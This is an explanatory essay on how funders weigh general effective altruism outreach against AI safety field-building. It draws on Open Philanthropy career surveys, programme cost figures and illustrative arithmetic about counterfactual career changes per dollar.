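# Funding broad effective altruism outreach versus AI safety field-building

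## The two kinds of outreach and how the argument began

Effective altruism (EA) is a project and a community devoted to using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members work on several problems, which they call cause areas: global health, farm animal welfare, pandemics, and the chance that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe. A funder who wants more people working on AI risk can pay for student groups, conferences and career advice that teach EA in general and let participants choose their own cause. The funder can instead pay for groups, courses and fellowships that focus on AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) from the first meeting and don't expect participants to care about EA. Since 2023, funders, organisers and career advisers have publicly debated how much money to move from general outreach to AI safety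 outreach.

General outreach is also called "cause-general". Many in the community call it "principles-first", the term used in the EA Forum's entry on *Principles- and cause-first movement building*, and contrast it with a cause-first approach, which promotes whichever causes the organiser thinks most important. Arden Koehler's *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (2023) described the principles-first approach as investing in any cause tentatively, only for as long as that cause seems to be the way to do the most good. Outreach for AI safety is usually called "field-building". Funders classify both as "capacity building", their term for grants that increase the number and skill of people working on a problem.

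In the *EA Survey 2020*, community members' average rating of global poverty as a cause had fallen steadily since 2015, while their ratings of AI risk and animal welfare had risen. Some of this change may be due to people joining and leaving the community rather than members changing their minds.

### Why a funder worried about AI paid for EA groups

The basic case for funding any kind of outreach is known in the field as the multiplier effect. Asya Bergal (2026) argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that if you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life, instead of spending that time on direct work yourself, you nearly double your lifetime contribution. This holds only if people are reasonably easy to persuade and the work you gave up wouldn't have been much better than theirs. Bergal makes grants on the capacity-building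 team at Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, so she is defending her own team's work.

Outreach meant to help with AI started with effective altruism (EA) more broadly, largely for historical reasons. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) estimates that only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, so there was hardly a field to recruit for. But there were many EA groups. Rethink Priorities' *EA groups survey 2020* drew responses from 222 local groups, around 95% of those known. Students joined these groups with a general wish to do good and heard the arguments about AI there, and some changed their plans.

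Open Philanthropy tried to measure how often this happened. In late 2020 it surveyed 217 people, most of them doing or interested in longtermist work. Such work is chosen for its effect on the long-run future, and AI risk is a large part of it, though not all. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* (2021) reported that the influences respondents credited most, across several ways of scoring the answers, included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), local and university EA groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. University groups received 65% to 75% of the credit given to groups of any kind, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40% to 55%.

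A second survey, in 2023, asked 329 people to name the top four influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Bergal reports that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an EA Global or EAGx conference. Far fewer named specialised AI safety programmes, with 2% naming the research fellowship now called MATS and 2% an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. These programmes were new and had had little time to change anyone's career.

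These numbers explain why an AI-minded funder kept paying for EA groups, but they support few other conclusions. Open Philanthropy invited people to the 2020 survey because it or its advisers already knew them and thought well of their prospects. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, noted that the respondents were much more engaged with EA than those who took the community's own open survey, as you'd expect from the way his team chose them. People who encountered EA and didn't stay involved are mostly missing. The published 2023 results list "university group" as a single category, without separating EA groups from AI safety groups.

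### What each programme does with a participant

A newcomer to an EA student group usually starts with an introductory course, which organisers often call a fellowship and which involves some weeks of set readings and small-group discussion. The course begins with how to compare ways of helping people and covers AI as one cause among several. Those who stay can attend talks, socials, discussion evenings and perhaps a weekend retreat. In *Why EA Community building* (2023), Rob Gledhill, who worked on CEA's groups team, thought that a person's first retreat often has an outsized effect, because being among others who take an unusual idea seriously gives them a sort of social permission to do the same. He also described the community as a filter that moves suitable people towards suitable openings, though he admitted that it also filters for people who enjoy the company of EAs.

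CEA supports these groups and runs EA Global, a series of conferences that people apply to attend. Local organisers run the smaller EAGx events. Talks fill the programme, but much of the value is supposed to come from one-to-one meetings, where a student can ask someone already doing the work about it. 80,000 Hours (roughly the number of hours in a working life) gives career advice. It publishes guides and a podcast, runs a job board, and offers calls in which an adviser helps a person compare options and introduces them to people in the field.

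An AI safety reading group does not cover the question of which problem to work on. In autumn 2022, students at Harvard and MIT met for two hours a week. They ate, read the assigned papers there, and then discussed them with a facilitator who had nearly always done research on the topic. The organisers promoted the course mainly as technically interesting and secondarily as morally important. Participants liked the material on interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) best. The organisers regretted leaving it until the seventh and eighth weeks, when many people had already dropped out.

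BlueDot Impact, which started in 2021, runs AI safety courses for a much larger audience and helps its students look for jobs. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot's team of seven has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. Some of them were already heading into the field, so BlueDot did not change all of those careers.

MATS comes later in a person's path and pairs people who want to do research with a working researcher. Most fellows carry out an independent project. They settle its scope with their mentor in the first weeks, write a proposal or research plan, check in regularly with the mentor and a research manager, and present a poster at a closing symposium. The summer 2026 programme ran for 12 weeks, and MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals and travel. By then 446 fellows had gone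 through the programme in four years. In 2026 MATS also moved to three cohorts a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building.

SPAR is a remote research mentorship programme, so participants don't have to move to Berkeley or London. Kairos, which runs SPAR, also advises and funds university AI safety groups and runs workshops for promising young people.

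Two of the career histories that Bergal collected show different routes into AI safety. Ryan Kidd helped organise the EA group at the University of Queensland during a physics doctorate. His interest in catastrophes went from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and then to AI after he read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's future. He took an AI safety course, joined the pilot round of MATS, and has co-led MATS since late 2022. Another respondent, Adam, thought as a boy that superintelligence would be frightening, but didn't expect it in his lifetime. He joined the Harvard AI safety reading group in college, made most of his close friends there, and met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at one of its retreats. He then did MATS at Redwood Research, Shlegeris's organisation, and stayed on to work there. EA outreach led Kidd to a cause he hadn't started with, while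 Adam already believed the problem was real and needed persuading only that it was urgent and that he could work on it. Bergal chose people whose work she admires, so these histories can't show how many people take each route.

The programmes also direct people to one another. The EA community's opportunities board listed the MATS Summer 2026 Fellow programme, and 80,000 Hours now counts its career advice as AI safety field-building. A funder could therefore classify some grants as either kind of outreach.

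### How the argument began

There was less to argue about before November 2022. That month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the best-known donors in effective altruism (EA), and his fall took away a large source of the movement's money and made some people wonder whether the EA name had become a liability. At the end of the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and over the following months newspapers and governments took up the risks of AI. Gledhill recalled that EA groups had spent years showing newcomers that worrying about AI wasn't "too weird". That was now less necessary, and a group could advertise AI safety on a campus poster and expect students to know roughly what it meant.

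The third development was the growth of AI safety groups on campus. Students founded the Harvard AI Safety Team in spring 2022, and a sister group, MIT AI Alignment, developed alongside it. By March 2023 The Harvard Crimson was reporting 35 members from the two universities and a fellowship for about 50 more students. The groups had resources that few student societies have: an office at Harvard, retreats attended by staff from AI companies, and more than a dozen organisers working over ten hours a week each, several of them close to full time. Their introductory course in autumn 2022 drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom some 60 were still attending late in the term. Attrition was worse at MIT, where the group had no office. Still, the groups offered a working alternative to the EA group on the kind of campus that many people in Open Philanthropy's survey had come from.

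People in EA organisations discussed what to make of this mostly in private. Ben West (2023), in *EA Strategy Fortnight (June 12-24)*, complained of a dearth of public discussion about strategy, particularly from people in leadership positions, and invited a number of them to publish on the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site, within the same two weeks. About half of those he approached agreed. He warned readers to treat the result as a convenience sample, skewed towards people who find it easy to write forum posts. About forty posts came out of it, going by the Forum's page for *EA Strategy Fortnight* (2023), on subjects from board recruitment to the welfare of digital minds. Three of them set out the main positions on EA outreach and AI safety field-building:

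- Gledhill, on 14 June, welcomed AI safety groups and concluded that EA community building was still very valuable and remained the right choice for a significant number of organisers.
- Koehler, on 24 June, concluded without much confidence that a modest shift of resources towards specific fields was warranted, alongside continued and substantial support for EA in general.
- Kuhan Jeyapragasan (2023), in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, posted on 26 June, concluded that he would direct more resources to AI safety groups on the margin, while EA groups should continue to some extent.

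Gledhill's job was to support EA groups. Jeyapragasan had run the EA group at Stanford and then spent the previous year helping to set up MIT AI Alignment, so he had experience with both kinds of outreach. He said he assumed that reducing existential risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good. Koehler's post began as an internal memo written several months earlier.

A fourth post, Jessica McCurdy's *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* (2023), accompanied Jeyapragasan's. McCurdy wrote it for student organisers deciding which sort of group to run, and deliberately leaned towards reasons for staying with EA. She roughly pictured a good outcome as well-run AI safety groups at the five to fifteen universities that matter most for AI, alongside EA groups at the same universities, where people would keep working on which problems deserve priority. West (2023),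 in *Some Reflections on EA Strategy Fortnight*, thought the event had succeeded in moving private conversations into the open, but wished that more people had engaged with Koehler's points, which he regularly made himself.

### What the disagreement is about

Nobody in this exchange wanted to close either kind of programme. They disagreed about where the marginal dollar, meaning the next one spent, should go. Readers soon lost track of this. One commenter on Jeyapragasan's post objected to putting "all our eggs in one highly speculative basket" and asked whether EA would be over as a movement if the case for AI safety proved overblown. Another pointed out that the proposal was about the margin and that EA groups still existed. The distinction also weakens the case for funding EA groups. Good results from 2015 to 2018, when Rose thinks most of the effects in his survey occurred, show that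 the average dollar did well then, but the next dollar might achieve less if it pays for an eleventh organiser at a university that already has ten.

The answer also depends on what the funder wants. If it cares mostly or only about AI risk, an EA group is a means of reducing that risk, and the funder should compare how much useful work on AI each programme would add for the same money, not counting people who would have entered the field anyway. A commenter on Gledhill's post asked why funders should keep funding EA in general if the money for community building comes mainly from an interest in AI safety. McCurdy thinks it is generally bad to build an EA group in order to steer people into particular careers, which is a further difficulty for a funder focused on AI risk.

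A funder who also values other causes, or who isn't sure that AI will still look like the top priority in ten years, has to count more than AI safety careers. Suppose, hypothetically, that the next $100,000 for EA groups would bring one additional person into AI safety and two into global health, while the same sum for AI safety groups would bring two people into AI safety and none into other fields. A funder who counts only AI safety careers should fund the AI safety groups. One who thinks a career in global health is worth more than half as much as a career in AI safety should fund the EA groups, even if both funders agree on every fact about the programmes.

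## Counting careers changed per dollar

For a funder who cares only about AI risk, the return on a dollar of outreach is the product of four numbers: how many people the dollar reaches, the chance that reaching one of them causes a counterfactual career change, the share of those changes that lead into AI safety, and how useful the average resulting career is. A counterfactual career change is a move into a line of work that wouldn't have happened, or would have happened later, without the programme. With a letter for each number:

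value per dollar = n × c × s × u

Nearly everyone who changes careers because of an AI safety course goes into AI safety, so the course's share *s* is close to 1. An EA group has a lower *s* because some of the people it influences choose other causes, such as malaria. To match the course, it has to reach more people per dollar (*n*), persuade a larger fraction of them to change careers (*c*) or attract people who are more useful (*u*).

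Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40% of the people whose careers an EA programme changes go into AI safety, that everyone whose career an AI safety programme changes does so, and that both sets of recruits are equally useful. The EA programme must then change 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as many careers per dollar to break even. If the funder thinks the other 60% of careers are worth half as much as a career in AI safety, each changed career counts for 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The EA programme then needs to change only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times as many. Other assumptions give other thresholds:

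| Share of EA recruits who enter AI safety | Other careers count for nothing | Other careers count a quarter | Other careers count half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.82 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.25 |

These thresholds also depend on how much good each person does. If people who came through EA did 1.5 times as much good in AI safety as people who came through an AI course, the threshold of 2.5 would fall to about 1.67.

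Most of these thresholds are small compared with the differences between individual grants. Claire Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, thought that the best tenth of her team's grantmaking did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, even among grants good enough to fund. This was her impression, and she published no supporting calculation. If she was even roughly right, a funder could lose more by backing a weak group than by backing the wrong kind of group.

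### Why pay recruiters at all

A funder could also skip outreach and pay for research. The usual answer is the multiplier argument.

The argument looks very strong on paper. Take a researcher who gives up one year of research to recruit other people, each of whom would then work for 40 years. If the recruits are as good as she is and would otherwise have done nothing useful, she comes out ahead if her year produces more than one-fortieth of a recruit. If they are a tenth as productive as she is, she needs a quarter of a recruit. If they would have entered the field anyway and she only brings them in six months sooner, she needs two equally good recruits just to break even. (The 40 years also assume that the work stays useful for that long, which many people in AI safety doubt.)

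The argument depends heavily on whether outreach changes what talented people work on, and Bergal offers her team's surveys as evidence that it does. It also depends on the value of the direct work that the recruiter gives up. Bergal says she has no rigorous method for estimating this, but her intuition is that many of the latest hires at places like METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help start a capacity-building organisation and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told her he didn't know how many of them had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it.

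80,000 Hours has some evidence that recruiters are scarcer than recruits. The policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with around 300 fellows in other kinds of work. These figures support paying for organisers, but they also raise doubts about the value of training more research fellows. According to 80,000 Hours, some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. A programme that adds one exceptional candidate may therefore do more than one that adds twenty ordinary candidates.

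Her team's research led Zabel to think that good direct work on a problem can attract people as effectively as outreach does, because it creates jobs and shows newcomers that progress is possible. A researcher who leaves to run a course therefore gives up some of her work's power to attract people, as well as the papers she would have written.

The multiplier applies to both an EA retreat and an AI safety reading group, so none of this favours either kind of outreach. To choose between them, a funder needs estimates of the four numbers.

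### What Open Philanthropy's surveys measured

The most detailed evidence on what changes people's careers comes from Open Philanthropy's surveys of 2020 and 2023. In 2020 its staff and their advisers looked for people whose prospects had risen since about mid-2017, and 217 of the 242 they invited replied. They offered each person $200 to fill in a form that probably took about three hours.

Respondents first listed anything since their teenage years that had raised their expected positive impact on the world relative to their peers, then chose the four most important items. They saw a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places connected with EA only after that, and rated each one. The order matters because people tend to credit names they see on a list. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents rated the listed names, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they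 had to come up with influences themselves.

The 2023 survey again asked for four top influences without suggesting any. Bergal reports that 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups led with 82 people (25%), while only six named MATS.

Gledhill had cited a larger figure for 2020, when 42% of respondents "mentioned" local groups. That figure and the 25% for 2023 probably come from different questions, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that groups lost influence. In 2020 Open Philanthropy also counted everyone who brought up an influence, however minor, anywhere in their free-text answers to the opening questions. Gledhill doesn't say which measure he used, but his wording fits that count. In the 2020 top-four question, fewer than 8% of respondents named the third-placed influence, which is some evidence that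 the 42% came from the free-text count. The categories also differ, since the 2020 survey grouped city and student groups together, while the 2023 table lists university groups separately.

Both surveys are decent evidence that outreach can change careers. Nearly 200 people doing work that a funder cares about named, without being prompted, something the funder had paid for, so at least some of it probably mattered. But 80,000 Hours overstates the result when it reports that over 60% of several hundred people in AI safety credited a specific field-building project. The survey covered work on global catastrophic risks more broadly, and many of the people behind that figure credited an EA conference, a university group of unspecified kind, or 80,000 Hours itself. A reader could easily take the figure as evidence for courses like BlueDot's, which the survey hardly measured.

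The surveys are much weaker evidence for choosing between EA groups and AI safety groups. The most obvious problem is that the funder chose the sample. It surveyed people who work on catastrophic risks, so the results show what led people into that work. The far larger *EA Survey 2020*, which was open to anyone in the community, also asked what had most influenced people's ability to do good, and GiveWell (which recommends charities, mostly in global health) was among the most common answers. GiveWell doesn't appear among the common influences in the funder's 2023 results. Careers that EA groups sent into other causes are mostly missing, so a funder who gives those careers half weight can't get the number it needs from these surveys.

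The surveys include only some of the people whose careers changed because of the outreach, and they omit people who heard the same talks and went into unrelated careers such as accounting. To estimate *c*, the chance that outreach changes a career, you need to know how many people the programme reached in total, including anyone it put off.

The answers also rely on people's memories of why they made a decision, often years later. Open Philanthropy's team examined 50 of the 2020 respondents and found that about a fifth had named an organisation, piece of writing or meeting place among their four most important influences, then ranked a different one above it a few pages later. Bergal adds that her team found the 2023 respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations, and that respondents may have had Open Philanthropy's grantees in mind because they knew who was asking. She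 says her team tries to correct for this when it uses the data.

Most AI safety courses and student groups were also too new to appear in the survey results. The people surveyed in 2020 had first heard of EA or related ideas in 2015 on average, and Open Philanthropy's staff guessed that people often take another two to four years to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. The 2023 survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022.

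Given the dates, most of the 82 people who named a university group probably meant an EA group, but an exact count would help. In the nine career histories that Bergal published in 2026, Neel Nanda, Catherine Brewer and Ryan Kidd credit EA groups at Cambridge, Oxford and Queensland, while Max Nadeau, Adam Kaufman and Gabriel Wu credit the AI safety community at Harvard. Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more of the people now doing important work came in through EA, and that newcomers now more often meet AI safety directly.

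Even with all of these problems fixed, the surveys would lack cost data. University groups got about fourteen times as many mentions as MATS in 2023. If funders had spent fourteen times as much on university groups over the relevant years, the two would have received about the same number of mentions per dollar. If funders had spent only four times as much, the groups would have received about three and a half times as many mentions per dollar as MATS.

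The 2020 survey gives a little evidence on usefulness, because advisers gave each respondent a confidential weight for the expected value of their career. University groups received 64% of the credit given to groups when respondents counted equally, and 76% when they were weighted. So university groups seem to have helped the people advisers rated most highly rather more than city groups did. It's hard to know how much of this is due to the groups, since Oxford and Harvard had selected their students before any organiser met them.

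### Several programmes, one career

Most people in these surveys had several influences, so mentions are a poor way to count careers. The 25 main entries in the 2023 table add up to 426 mentions from 329 people. If each programme counted every mention as a career it had changed, the programmes together would claim more careers than there were people.

The University of Queensland's EA group, the Icecone workshop and MATS could each count Ryan Kidd's career change in an annual report, for example. He ranks the EA group first among his influences because it introduced him to AI safety and gave him practice running projects. *The Precipice* comes second. Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk that brought him from Australia to meet researchers and funders, is third, and the MATS reading group and research phase are further down his list.

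Suppose Kidd would have stayed in physics if either the EA group or MATS had been missing. Each programme can then truthfully claim his career change, and a funder who adds up their claims counts two careers. If instead either programme would have been enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though together they produced a career. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint credit, averages what each programme adds over every order in which the programmes could have arrived. It gives each of them half a career in both cases.

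To decide where the marginal dollar should go, a funder still needs the counterfactual figure, meaning what would change if this grant disappeared and everything else stayed in place. But the funder can't add those figures across programmes, or divide each programme's budget by the career changes it claims and treat the results as independent prices. If Kidd needed both the EA group and MATS, MATS's good record depends partly on the group, and closing the group because MATS looked cheaper would make MATS less effective.

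Another difficulty is that a survey would record one mention of a university group each for Catherine Brewer and Kaufman, although the groups seem to have affected them differently. Brewer found 80,000 Hours online before university, read *Doing Good Better*, joined in with the Oxford EA group, and argued about AI with friends there. Someone from the group suggested a summer fellowship, now called ERA, and another at GovAI followed, which Brewer found even more helpful. Asked what mattered most, Brewer guessed that being around people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety had brought the change forward by perhaps six months, or an eightieth of a 40-year career. Kaufman, by contrast, thinks that without Harvard's AI safety group he might have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do.

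The same overlap occurs among AI safety programmes. A commenter on *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* said they left a job, spent four months on a project at the camp while taking AI Safety Fundamentals, and then attended two rounds of MATS before becoming an independent researcher. All three programmes could count that person as a success, and the commenter mentioned no EA group. A funder who discounts EA groups' claims for overlap therefore has to discount AI safety programmes' claims too.

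### How much BlueDot's result depends on one assumption

In the formula, *c* counts only the career moves that the course caused, so it is not the same as the share of people reached who now have full-time AI safety jobs. For BlueDot Impact, that share is about one in seven, or nearly 1,000 people.

80,000 Hours allows for this by assuming BlueDot made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join. That gives the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each of BlueDot's seven staff. 80,000 Hours offers the 10% as a cautious guess. It says in a footnote that a full account would have to include alumni who take jobs later, alumni who eventually leave the field, and the work of course facilitators who aren't on the staff. It still thinks 100 is a reasonable approximation.

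The cost per career changed depends heavily on that 10%. Suppose BlueDot had spent $10 million in total, a figure invented here to keep the arithmetic simple. If 2% of the 1,000 owe their careers to the course, that is 20 careers at $500,000 each. At 10% it is 100 careers at $100,000 each, and at 40% it is 400 careers at $25,000 each. The cost per career varies twentyfold across this range, while the thresholds for choosing between EA and AI safety outreach mostly lie between 1.25 and 2.5, so the estimate is too uncertain to settle the choice.

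Many programmes have more suitable applicants than places, so they could narrow this range with a controlled comparison. An organiser could admit the clearly strong candidates, reject the clearly weak, and draw lots among the rest, then check three years later how many of those admitted and rejected by lot work in AI safety. The autumn 2022 course at Harvard and MIT had about 100 more applicants than participants, so its organisers could have tried this, but one term at two universities involves too few people. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 people in each group. BlueDot reaches enough people to do this within a few years. Rejected applicants would probably find another course, so the trial would measure what BlueDot adds when alternatives are available, which is what a funder deciding where to give the next dollar wants to know. Neither of Open Philanthropy's surveys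 had such a comparison group.

### Published prices

Arb Research assessed AI Safety Camp, a short program for newcomers, by surveying and tracking participants. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Arb concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. That works out to about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant.

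Arb looked for similar estimates for other programmes, including MATS, but found none. For comparison, it used grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays individuals to study or do research, to estimate that training someone in AI safety for a year costs $53,000. That would be the cost of adding one researcher only if every such grant produced a researcher who wouldn't have become one without it.

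The stipend and computing budget for MATS in summer 2026 gives a rough lower limit on its cost per new AI safety researcher. That budget was $27,000 per fellow, before housing, meals, travel and staff. If half of the fellows wouldn't otherwise have become AI safety researchers, the cost is at least $54,000 per new researcher. If a tenth wouldn't have, it is at least $270,000. By this measure, MATS could hardly ever produce a new researcher for less money than AI Safety Camp.

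But this is a strange way to judge MATS, since many of its fellows have already decided to work on AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn had been preparing for AI safety research for years when he joined in early 2023, but he told Bergal that Apollo Research, which he later founded, definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. In the formula, nearly all of what MATS did for him belongs under *u*, his usefulness, which a cost per new researcher leaves out.

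It is also fairer to compare EA groups with AI safety programmes that meet people at the same stage. An introductory EA course and an introductory AI safety course do similar things for similar students, and both require food, books and some organisers' time, so their costs per person are probably close. Compared with MATS, an EA group looks very cheap per person reached and very expensive per researcher trained, but neither comparison helps much in deciding where the next dollar should go.

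Different programmes can be compared on a common scale. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* used models built for the Center for AI Safety to estimate the benefits of four student programmes in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of research weighted for quality. The four were the Atlas Fellowship (mainly a rationality programme, with some AI safety content), a machine learning safety course, a student group at a top university, and research stipends for undergraduates. This scale improves on counting heads, but the models include only benefits to technical AI safety research, so they assign no value to careers in AI policy or global health. They therefore match the column in the table at the start of this section that is harshest on general programmes. The post acknowledges this limit, and its models were meant to support decisions, not determine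 them.

On the EA side, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) published costs and results for its grants to local groups. In 2020 it spent $1.32 million on these grants, which paid for the equivalent of 20 full-time organisers in 20 groups, or about $66,000 per organiser. It judged that 10 grants from 2019 had produced 64 weak cases of impact, 19 moderate ones and 3 strong ones, or 6.4, 1.9 and 0.3 per grant.

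Dividing the money by the cases would mix different years, because the spending is from 2020 and the cases come from grants made the year before. CEA also expected later grants to do better, and a "case of impact" needn't be a career change, let alone one into AI safety. Still, 3 strong cases out of 86 suggest that a small number of people account for much of what a group achieves, which any average cost per case would hide.

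CEA knows more about its groups than it has published. The forum post *CEA should publish what it has learned about group support work* quotes a private reply in which CEA said that a full public account would take a lot of staff time and have to leave out some of the most important things, so it preferred to talk with people doing similar work. That's understandable, but an outside funder who wants to compare an EA group with an AI safety group has to ask for the data privately or guess.

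### Dollars or hours

In 2022 Open Philanthropy's team had largely stopped ranking its grants by results per dollar. Money for longtermist projects had grown quickly, while people who shared the team's aims and could run programmes were hard to find. Zabel wrote that the team now usually put "time-effectiveness" ahead of cost-effectiveness, meaning it tried to get more useful work for each hour of skilled labour, even at a higher price. For example, she thought scholarships generally did less per dollar than career advice from 80,000 Hours but needed fewer hours from advisers, so a funder with plenty of money and few advisers could reasonably prefer them.

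She also worried about measurability bias, the tendency to favour grants with impressive numbers. On reflection, she leaned slightly towards helping exceptionally promising people become more involved, even though this produces small numbers. Ranking grants by careers changed per dollar would instead push a funder towards whatever reaches the most people.

Zabel wrote before FTX collapsed, when money was unusually easy to find. It may become easier to find again. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible, though far from guaranteed, that an Anthropic stock market listing could soon bring a surge of donations to AI safety.

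If that happens, the hours a programme uses will matter more than its budget, and the comparison may shift a little towards EA groups. Research fellowships need mentors who could otherwise be doing research, and the Harvard and MIT reading groups relied on facilitators with research experience. A keen student who has done the reading can usually run an introductory EA course. But the calculation should also include the student's time, since someone who spends two years running an EA group might have spent them learning to do AI safety research.

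## Who each kind of outreach attracts

Introductory courses that cost the same per student can attract very different students. Jeyapragasan, who helped set up MIT's AI safety group, reported in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* that the AI safety programmes there had received about five times as many applications as the EA programmes over the previous year, with similar amounts of outreach.

The gap was even wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen students who took part in the AI safety programmes had done significant research or had excelled in international competitions such as the maths and computer science olympiads. Very few students like that took part in the EA programmes. Jeyapragasan thought the pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, though the gaps were somewhat smaller. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon also saw a lot of interest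 in AI safety there, and noticed that few people came to both kinds of event.

Graduate students and professors also engaged much more with AI safety groups than with groups focused on EA or existential risk. This may matter more than the undergraduate numbers, because a doctoral student in machine learning can move to a safety topic within months and a professor can supervise others, while a first-year undergraduate usually needs years of training.

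If these figures are typical, an EA programme has to send five times as large a share of its applicants into AI safety to produce as many recruits as an AI safety programme, and its recruits will probably have weaker technical records.

### From applications to careers

Applying for a course is a much smaller commitment than changing career. In the autumn 2022 Harvard and MIT course, fewer than half of those enrolled were still attending late in the term. Jeyapragasan said that AI safety groups hadn't been active long enough for him to be confident that promising early signs would lead to long-term impact, and that EA outreach had a longer track record. His samples were also small.

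Many of those students have probably graduated since, so someone could now check what they went on to do. But even for the fellowships, Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, could find no study of the most important figure, which is how many fellows would have entered AI safety without their fellowship. Chris Clay had already collected more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships and publicly asked for someone to estimate that number.

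The timing of the MIT comparison is another problem. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that academic year, and some of the five-to-one gap may reflect students' growing interest in AI. That interest makes it easier for an AI safety group to attract students, but more of them would have found the subject anyway, so the group deserves less credit for each one. Jeyapragasan saw this problem and thought that proactive outreach about AI safety might be much less useful from then on than it had been six months earlier.

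MIT is also an unusually technical university. The gap would probably be smaller at a university where most students read law or politics.

### Why technical people come

Jeyapragasan argues that people with the skills for a subject are more likely to come to an event if its advertising names that subject. A student who enjoys machine learning can join an AI safety reading group because the papers look interesting, without first deciding to devote her career to doing good. She also gains career capital, meaning skills, knowledge and contacts that help her get later jobs, even if she leaves AI safety.

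The same applies to organisers. Someone who runs an AI safety group has to understand the material fairly well, which filters out people who don't want to learn it and makes it easier for the rest to move into research later. Jeyapragasan thought ordinary EA groups lack this filter. He expected organising an AI safety group to appeal especially to students who don't want to spend their whole careers on outreach.

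He also thought that people can work on AI risk without accepting impartial altruism, the view that everyone's interests count equally, including those of future people. Judging by the people he knew, it wasn't the main motive for a large portion, and perhaps most, of those working full time on existential risk from AI. If he's right, an EA course spends its first weeks arguing for a premise that many AI safety workers don't rely on, and it may lose students who reject that premise but would be good at the work.

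Losing even a few of the most capable students could greatly reduce a course's impact. 80,000 Hours warns that these people may be the easiest in an audience to discourage, since they often have high standards and good alternatives. This is a reason to worry as much about weak technical content in an AI safety course as about moral philosophy in an EA course.

### The people an AI framing would miss

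Gledhill made the case for general outreach in *Why EA Community building*, published twelve days before Jeyapragasan's post. He argued that questions like "how do I do the most good" have attracted many talented people, some of whom AI safety wouldn't have attracted. He also expected AI safety to attract some people whom general outreach wouldn't, so he wanted both kinds of group to exist.

Jeyapragasan also thought, without giving figures, that many of the people he expected to have the most impact had joined EA first and switched to AI later, and that an AI safety group wouldn't have attracted them at the start. Ryan Kidd, whose interest in catastrophes began with climate activism, fits this description. But these people chose their careers when few students had heard of AI risk. A climate activist starting university in 2026 will hear about it without an EA group, so EA groups may now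 add fewer such people to the field than they used to.

Some organisers compare the choice to a company deciding where to recruit. A specialised college has more people already trained for the job, while a general careers fair at a top university may have people with more potential, who can change direction or go into management. The analogy works only if EA groups attract people who are at least as able overall. The olympiad winners at MIT went to the AI safety programmes, which is some evidence against this, although olympiads don't test whether someone can run an organisation.

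People who work on EA outreach have guessed that, for the same money, general outreach produces 30% to 90% as much labour for a given cause as outreach dedicated to that cause. Nobody has published data behind this range. Suppose half of an EA programme's recruits go into AI safety and half go into other causes. At 90%, a funder should prefer the EA programme if they value each of the other careers at more than about a ninth of an AI safety career. At 30%, they would have to value each of the other careers at more than twice as much as an AI safety career. A funder who cares only about AI safety should choose the dedicated programme anywhere in the range.

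### Who stays

Some organisers of AI safety student groups report that the vast majority of their members have no interest in EA, but that a large fraction of the members who go on to careers in AI safety are involved in EA. This evidence is second-hand and includes no numbers. If it's true, it could offset much of the advantage in applications.

For example, suppose a group has 100 members, 10 of whom are interested in EA. Ten members go on to work in AI safety, and five of them are interested in EA. Half of the members interested in EA have entered the field, compared with about 6% of the others.

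It's hard to know what would cause a difference like that. Concern for other people may help someone persist through a year of rejected applications. The EA community may introduce its members to employers, or employers may prefer applicants who talk the way they do. These students may also have already decided to work on AI risk and joined every relevant group on campus, in which case the groups didn't change their careers. This report is a reason to fund EA outreach only if EA ideas or contacts caused the difference.

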